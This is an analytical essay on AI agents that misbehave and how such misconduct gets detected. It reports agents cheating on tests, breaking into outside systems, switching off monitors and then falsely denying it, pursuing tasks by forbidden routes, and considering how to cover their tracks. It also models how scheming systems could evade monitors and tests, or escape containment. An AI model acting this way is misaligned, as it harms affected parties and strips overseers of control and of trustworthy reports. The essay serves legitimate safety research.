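OpenAI's agents had also turned a German wiki into a message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that the agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting their messages, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network, apparently people, first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

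If those visitors were staff investigating the problem, OpenAI took about four weeks to find it. The public learned of it only in September, from outside researchers. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such cases. The agents persistently kept their message board going but made no obvious effort to hide it, since anyone could read the wiki.

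Fortune (2026) found that AI agents had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Each request left an entry in a log that anyone could read, and the entries included one user's access key and the agents' searches for FBI crime data. This would be a serious slip for a human intruder, but the agents may not have been trying to keep anything secret.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. That delay of about three months is a poor measure of how soon the breach could have been discovered, because OpenAI may have known about it for some of that time. It is also unclear whether the agent tried to hide the breach.

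### Cases that later reviews uncovered

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. A contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. By thezvi's account, this affected 141,006 test runs, so about one run in 47,000 led to a break-in. The models at first treated the companies as part of the test. In one case, the model realised that the target was real and stopped. In the other two, it carried on, and a malicious software package it uploaded was downloaded 15 times.

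The evidence had been in Anthropic's records, but nobody had looked for it. The models also had little reason to hide it, at least while they believed they were attacking a practice target. These cases show that people can miss evidence even in a complete log if they have no reason to read it.

OpenAI also reviewed millions of past runs and found misconduct it had missed during training. One agent had to recreate a program it could test but not see, so it got into where the program was stored and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time. Both agents received a reward for completing their tasks.

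Failing to catch an offence in training may do more harm than the offence itself, because the model is then rewarded for it and becomes more likely to repeat it. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run went on. That run contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### What models gave away themselves

A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across test answers on a badly configured machine. Anthropic caught this as it happened, largely by luck, because it was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool showed the model thinking about how to cover its tracks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the model did not know that anyone could read these thoughts. It had not made a slip in the ordinary sense, since its thoughts gave it away.

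In another test, Mythos hacked its way onto the internet and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic thought it was trying to demonstrate its success. The criminals who posted evidence of their work on Telegram did something similar. Mythos's posts are hard to reconcile with a plan to stay hidden, although the same family of models considered concealment on another occasion.

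On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent making a repair on 3 October switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. In the other case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitor to match another version of the code. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

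Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. These cases go further than those on METR's earlier list, in which no agent had effectively disabled a monitor. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month.

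### Sorting the cases by what exposed them

The table includes the agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service, which happened before the Hugging Face attack.

| Case | What exposed it | How long it took | Attempt to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's service | Routine alerts | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days to find the takeover | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | Outside victim | 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | Yes, from a supposed scorer |
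| German wiki | Outside moderator | Up to about 4 weeks | No clear sign |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | About 3 months for the government | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Later review | Until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | No clear sign |
| Mythos and the test answers | A tool reading its internal activity | Immediate | Considered it |
| Mythos posting its exploit | Its own words, if anyone found them | Unclear | No |
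| Alerts switched off in October | Unclear | 17 days at most | No clear sign |
| Monitor removed in October | Unclear | Unclear | False denial |

Routine alerts quickly revealed that something was wrong, but OpenAI's staff did not at first recognise how serious it was. They had evidence before they realised there was an offender to look for, whereas investigators in most of the criminal cases were already looking for an offender and needed evidence.

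Outside victims won't reliably discover AI misconduct. Hugging Face, which did most to reveal the July attack, had its own security staff and a strong reason to investigate. If an agent stayed within its developer's systems and quietly spoiled the company's safety research, nobody outside the company would notice.

### Over-persistence and scheming

Most of these cases look like over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task after running out of permitted ways to do it. Impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger for the Hugging Face attack. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed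 to reason.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies blamed such tasks, along with minor operational mistakes. OpenAI had already paused access to a long-running model because it took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something it shouldn't.

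If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 1% chance of breaking a rule at least once in a 100-step task and about a 63% chance in a 10,000-step task. Longer tasks can therefore produce many more incidents even if the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step.

An AI system that breaks rules is scheming only if it is also hiding aims of its own. The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever the agents gave a reason to tamper with their logs, it was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. It reports that agents' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in its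 public products. A fixed hidden aim should be harder to remove by changing the instructions, although a scheming system might also behave better if those instructions made it suspect it was being watched.

This explanation is uncertain. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in. OpenAI says the October cases may be examples of "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation for them. The false denial fits this explanation least well, because removing the monitor may have helped the agent finish the task but denying it did not. The agent may also have given a wrong account of its work without meaning to deceive anyone.

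Astral Codex Ten argues that over-persistence should not be much comfort, because people worried about AI had predicted exactly this kind of system, one that pursues success at its task in ways its developers never intended. A smarter version might also hide its cheating from people if being found out would keep it from succeeding, even if it had no long-term plan.

Even so, the cases are poor evidence about how often a scheming system would slip, and more cases of the same kind would add little. An agent that is not hiding from its developer has no reason to conceal anything in its written reasoning, so what it reveals there is not a mistake. Much of this behaviour is closer to an employee's deliberate shortcut than to a slip.

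The clearest slips in these records came from agents that were trying to hide something. Some deleted log files even though they suspected, correctly, that the real record was elsewhere. Many misjudged how ExploitGym would score them. Capable models can evidently misunderstand the oversight they face, but in July they overestimated it and took more precautions as a result, so the error did not help anyone catch them.

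### Counting the cases that nobody caught

No published source counts undetected misconduct by AI agents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to notice. The 44 cases on its list also depend heavily on who publishes: 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and 18 from METR's own tests. These counts reflect disclosure more than which company's models behave worse. The missing cases may be the ones in which the system hid best, as with criminals who are never caught.

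Developers have one advantage over the police: they can record nearly everything an agent does and search the record again later. OpenAI and Anthropic found cases this way, but in their reviews neither says how many remain undiscovered. OpenAI says hindsight made it better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the July attack, but that leaves open how well it would find other kinds.

Wijk and colleagues came closer to measuring how much activity was missing from their logs. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to an agent whose log they had. From this they estimated that the agents with logs had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The same method could show how complete other investigations are, but it covers only agents that left a message, and some had also communicated elsewhere.

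Comparing two independent ways of finding misconduct would also help. OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that this monitor caught every incident that staff had reported, and others that would have gone unnoticed. How reassuring this is depends on how many incidents staff reported. If they reported 30, and those were a random sample of all incidents, the monitor's true catch rate could still be as low as about 90%, at 95% confidence. With 300 reports, it could be as low as about 99%. But staff probably report the most obvious incidents, which a monitor is also most likely to catch, so the true rate could be well below either figure.

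## Whether oversight can count on AI slips

Past incidents give little idea of how often a scheming system would slip, so overseers who hope to catch one through its slips have to rely on arguments and partial evidence. The arguments for counting on slips are that weak systems will try before strong ones, that many copies will make many attempts, and that overseers who catch one copy learn about all of them. The arguments against are that copies share strengths as well as faults, that training may select for the systems that hide best, and that a single successful attempt may be irreversible.

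### Whether weaker systems will try first

One argument for expecting slips is called the Leeroy Jenkins principle. It is named after a player in a well-known World of Warcraft video who charges at the enemy while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. According to the principle, the most overconfident AI system will attack first and fail, and this "warning shot" will put people on guard against more capable systems.

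Suppose that 1,000 scheming systems each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of taking control. Each estimates the time it needs, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most of the systems may judge the time well, but the first attack comes from the one with the lowest estimate, which will be about 3.5 years on average. With ten systems it would be about 6.9 years, and with three about 8.3.

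Waiting is also dangerous for a scheming system, because its developer might retire it or a stronger system with different aims might act first. An early, weak system therefore has some reason to act even when it is unlikely to succeed.

However, the calculation assumes that the systems' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest of the 1,000 estimates averages about eight years instead of 3.5. Copies of one model would probably share nearly all their errors, so 1,000 copies may produce no early attacker. Very cautious systems would also weaken the principle, since one that waits until it is almost certain of winning might win even if it has misjudged the time. Rapid progress would weaken it too. If early systems expect to need many decades, even the overconfident ones will plan to wait, and later systems that need less time may act before them.

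Current AI systems seem to misbehave even when doing so leaves evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that they are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat. But a model loses little if its cheating fails, whereas a failed attempt to seize control could lead its developer to delete it. A scheming system might therefore cheat freely but still wait for a better chance to attempt anything larger.

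### What one captured copy reveals

All copies of an AI model run on the same trained network, so a developer who catches one copy can investigate or withdraw them all, whereas arresting one burglar doesn't stop the others. If copies slip independently, even a rare slip becomes likely once thousands of them are running. A discovery may also matter for more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a hidden aim in one would concern users of both.

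Catching a model misbehaving shows what it can do, but copies of it may behave very differently in other circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the basic set-up, an agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. A developer who had tested only agents working alone would have underestimated the worst-case rate about 13-fold.

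Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As cheating spreads, overseers have more attempts to catch, and in another experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But catching the cheats did not stop agents that saw them from cheating, and 34% of agents went on to cheat even though the shared record marked nearly every cheat as rejected.

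Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a teammate cheated and nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second. A warning did much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating. So when a slip goes undetected, the offender goes free and other copies may also treat the offence as permitted.

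These agents cheated openly rather than scheming, on a single kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes an informal check in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, encountered a planted cheat 200 times. It never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. With no copying in 200 runs, the true copying rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 15,000 cases in a million runs.

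Some copies might inform on others, as accomplices do in human conspiracies. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37, and one agent found a way to fool the automatic marker. Over the next 27 minutes the trick spread, and the group faked solutions to the other 34. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

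Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no current evidence that any of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to report or stop the group. It suggests that the agents most likely to find the shared message board were those already looking for ways to cheat. Overseers most need agents to report each other when a model is scheming, but that is also when reports are least likely, because copies of the model would probably share its aims.

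### When copies share the same strengths

Suppose a developer has unknowingly trained a scheming model. Of all the scheming systems it might have produced, 30% never slip and the rest slip in 5% of attempts. Over 50 attempts, a system that can slip has a 92% chance of doing so at least once. The chance that the developer's model exposes itself is therefore

0.7 × (1 − 0.95^50) = 65%

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that somebody notices every slip. If 50 attempts pass without one, the chance that the model is of the kind that never slips rises from 30% to

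0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^50) = 85%

The average slip rate across all the possible systems is 3.5%. The table shows how misleading it would be to treat every attempt as having an independent 3.5% chance of a slip.

| Attempts | Exposed, if every attempt had a 3.5% chance | Exposed, if 30% of systems never slip | Chance that a scheming system with a clean record never slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
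| 50 | 83% | 65% | 85% |
| 100 | 97% | 70% | 99% |

More attempts help at first, but exposure can never exceed 70%. Running more copies cannot help with a model that does not slip.

By the same figures, if 1,000 unconnected criminals each made 50 attempts, about 650 would expose themselves. If 1,000 copies of one model each made 50 attempts, there is a 70% chance that nearly all would expose themselves and a 30% chance that none would. A developer with one leading model therefore cannot plan around an average as a police force can, because it will get one of these two outcomes.

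A clean record is still some evidence that a model isn't scheming, because an honest model would also have one. If a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model is scheming, 50 clean opportunities lower that suspicion to 3.8%, and further ones cannot lower it below 3.2%. These figures assume that a scheming model would have made an attempt each time. If half of scheming models make no attempts while anyone might be watching, 50 clean opportunities lower the suspicion only to 7%.

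Nobody has measured what share of scheming systems never slip, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. Fifty attempts would expose 83% of scheming systems if 10% never slipped, but only 37% if 60% never slipped.

### Training against the slips that get caught

Developers usually respond to misbehaviour by training the model not to repeat it. This training may remove the aim behind the behaviour or only the signs that revealed it. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor that could detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. Vaid also cites later work that found concealment even when training penalised only the model's final actions.

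Continuing the example, suppose 100 possible scheming systems make 50 attempts each, about 65 expose themselves, and the developer retrains those 65. If retraining removes the hidden aim in 80% of cases and teaches concealment in the other 20%, about 52 systems become safe and 13 learn to hide. The number of scheming systems falls from 100 to 48, but the number that never slip rises from 30 to 43. Retraining is worthwhile in this example, but it makes slips much less useful for finding the scheming systems that remain.

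A fall in incidents can also hide a rise in risk if each incident becomes more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned "by a significant margin". Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If incidents become ten times rarer but each does 20 times as much harm, expected harm doubles, and overseers have a tenth as many chances to learn from mistakes.

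Anthropic's more recent results show how quickly visible misbehaviour can fall. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

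### Behaving well in a suspected test

Evaluation awareness makes a clean test record less reassuring, since a scheming system could behave well whenever it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

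Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them. It could misbehave in 78% of the remaining scenarios and still have an overall misbehavior rate of 3.1%. A low overall rate therefore doesn't rule out frequent misbehavior when the model doesn't suspect a test. This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the two figures come from different tests and a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility.

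Other figures suggest that awareness explains only part of the improvement. In Anthropic's audits, where investigators examined the model's internal activity, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). If models misbehaved only when awareness did not affect them, that rise would reduce misbehaviour by about an eighth. But misuse of outside credentials and files fell by more than nine-tenths between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Better training therefore probably explains much of the fall, unless models recognise sandbox tests far more easily than audits, or Mythos 5 was much less aware than Mythos 5.1.

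This reasoning is indirect because, as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of tests changes the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the tests.

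A model's suspicion that it is being tested can lead to bad behaviour as well as good. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, giving invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model may therefore expose itself because it wrongly thinks nothing is at stake.

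The most important question is whether a scheming system can tell tests from real work. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 95% of real jobs, and behaves well whenever it suspects one, it would misbehave almost as rarely in real jobs as in tests. Its suspicion would deter it, much as hidden trackers protected even cars that didn't have them. But if it suspects a test in only 20% of real jobs, it could misbehave 20 times as often in them as in tests. AISI's 96% figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show how often a system suspects a test in real jobs.

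### Growing skill and irreversible success

A system trying to hide will slip less often as it becomes more skilled. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

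This version of the model had its safeguards off and was following instructions, so the result measures ability rather than inclination. A different unnamed model scored 32%, which suggests the skill does not rise steadily from one model to the next. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Stronger containment may therefore produce more slips, by forcing a system to take more complex actions to escape.

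Written reasoning may also come to contain fewer slips. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A system that can plan more without writing anything down is less likely to reveal its plans in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

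Slips are most valuable when failures come well before success. Let e be the chance that an attempt leads to exposure that stops the system for good, and w the chance that it succeeds irreversibly. Otherwise the attempt achieves nothing and the system tries again. If these chances stay constant, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

w / (w + e)

If an AI keeps trying to subvert oversight, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing it and a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that it succeeds before it is exposed is about 2%. If the AI becomes more skilled, so that each attempt has a 2% chance of exposure and a 1% chance of success, that figure rises to 33%. Overseers would still see more failures than successes, but one success would end their chances to learn.

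Some people expect plenty of warning because they think a system that still makes mistakes at everything else is unlikely to hide its aims perfectly. This is a good reason to expect early failures. But a developer may respond to each failure by making the behaviour rarer without removing its cause, and then train a more capable model. The decisive test of the developer's improved monitoring would come only when a system could succeed in pursuing hidden aims, and nobody could repeat the test if the monitoring failed.

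### Noticing a slip and acting on it

An AI's slip improves safety only if someone notices it and responds in time. If a scheming system has a 65% chance of slipping, and overseers have a 70% chance of noticing the slip and a 50% chance of then acting in time, the chance of stopping the system is only about 23%.

The response can be slow even when detection is fast. Rein links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. By comparison, the trick in DeepMind's experiment spread through the group in 27 minutes.

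Searches of old records can also miss slips. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search that found three break-ins had overlooked a set of transcripts. The company found a fourth break-in there in August, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true catch rate could be as low as 47%.

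Using AI to look for slips introduces another shared weakness, because a monitor that is a copy of the system it watches may have the same blind spots or aims. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI models have already helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such tools. Human testers would be more independent, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of computing.

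Overseers may also explain a slip away, for example because the model wrote that it believed its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, the more often models mention that they suspect a test, the easier it becomes to dismiss what they do in it.

Some recent slips changed a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. Anthropic released the model anyway. Two months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from the next version was still low. If so, releasing the models was reasonable, but these slips have therefore not yet shown whether a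 developer would give up a valuable model because of a slip.

### Comparing AI systems with human offenders

People learn to avoid getting caught slowly and mostly from their own experience. Offenders' use of precautions levelled off decades ago, even though knowledge of forensic methods kept spreading. By contrast, a developer can change every copy of a model with one round of training, and AI agents can share a method in minutes. Later models may also learn from published accounts of how earlier ones got caught.

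A single copy, however, can forget what it has learned. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Unlike a human offender, who remembers earlier crimes, an AI agent may have to pass on its experience through notes or messages that overseers can find.

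Tiredness and alcohol make people careless but don't affect AI agents. Anthropic points out that agents can work longer than people and know about more subjects than any one person, though they tend to invent facts and game the measures of their success. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An agent hiding something during a week of work might therefore still slip, much as a distracted employee might.

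Some criminals give themselves away by boasting about their crimes. Mythos's unprompted posts about its own break-out resembled boasting, but they more likely came from training that rewards visible success. Developers could remove that habit because they do not want a model publishing security flaws, without intending to make it more secretive. Police can expect to keep benefiting from criminals' boasting, because human vanity is harder to remove.

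AI systems can make far more attempts than people. A violent offender may commit only a few crimes before an arrest, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of an agent in a day and record them all. A copy also has no prison sentence to fear, which could make it reckless. But if it cares about aims it shares with the other copies, it has more to lose than a human criminal, because catching one copy could expose them all. This gives a scheming system a reason to make fewer attempts.
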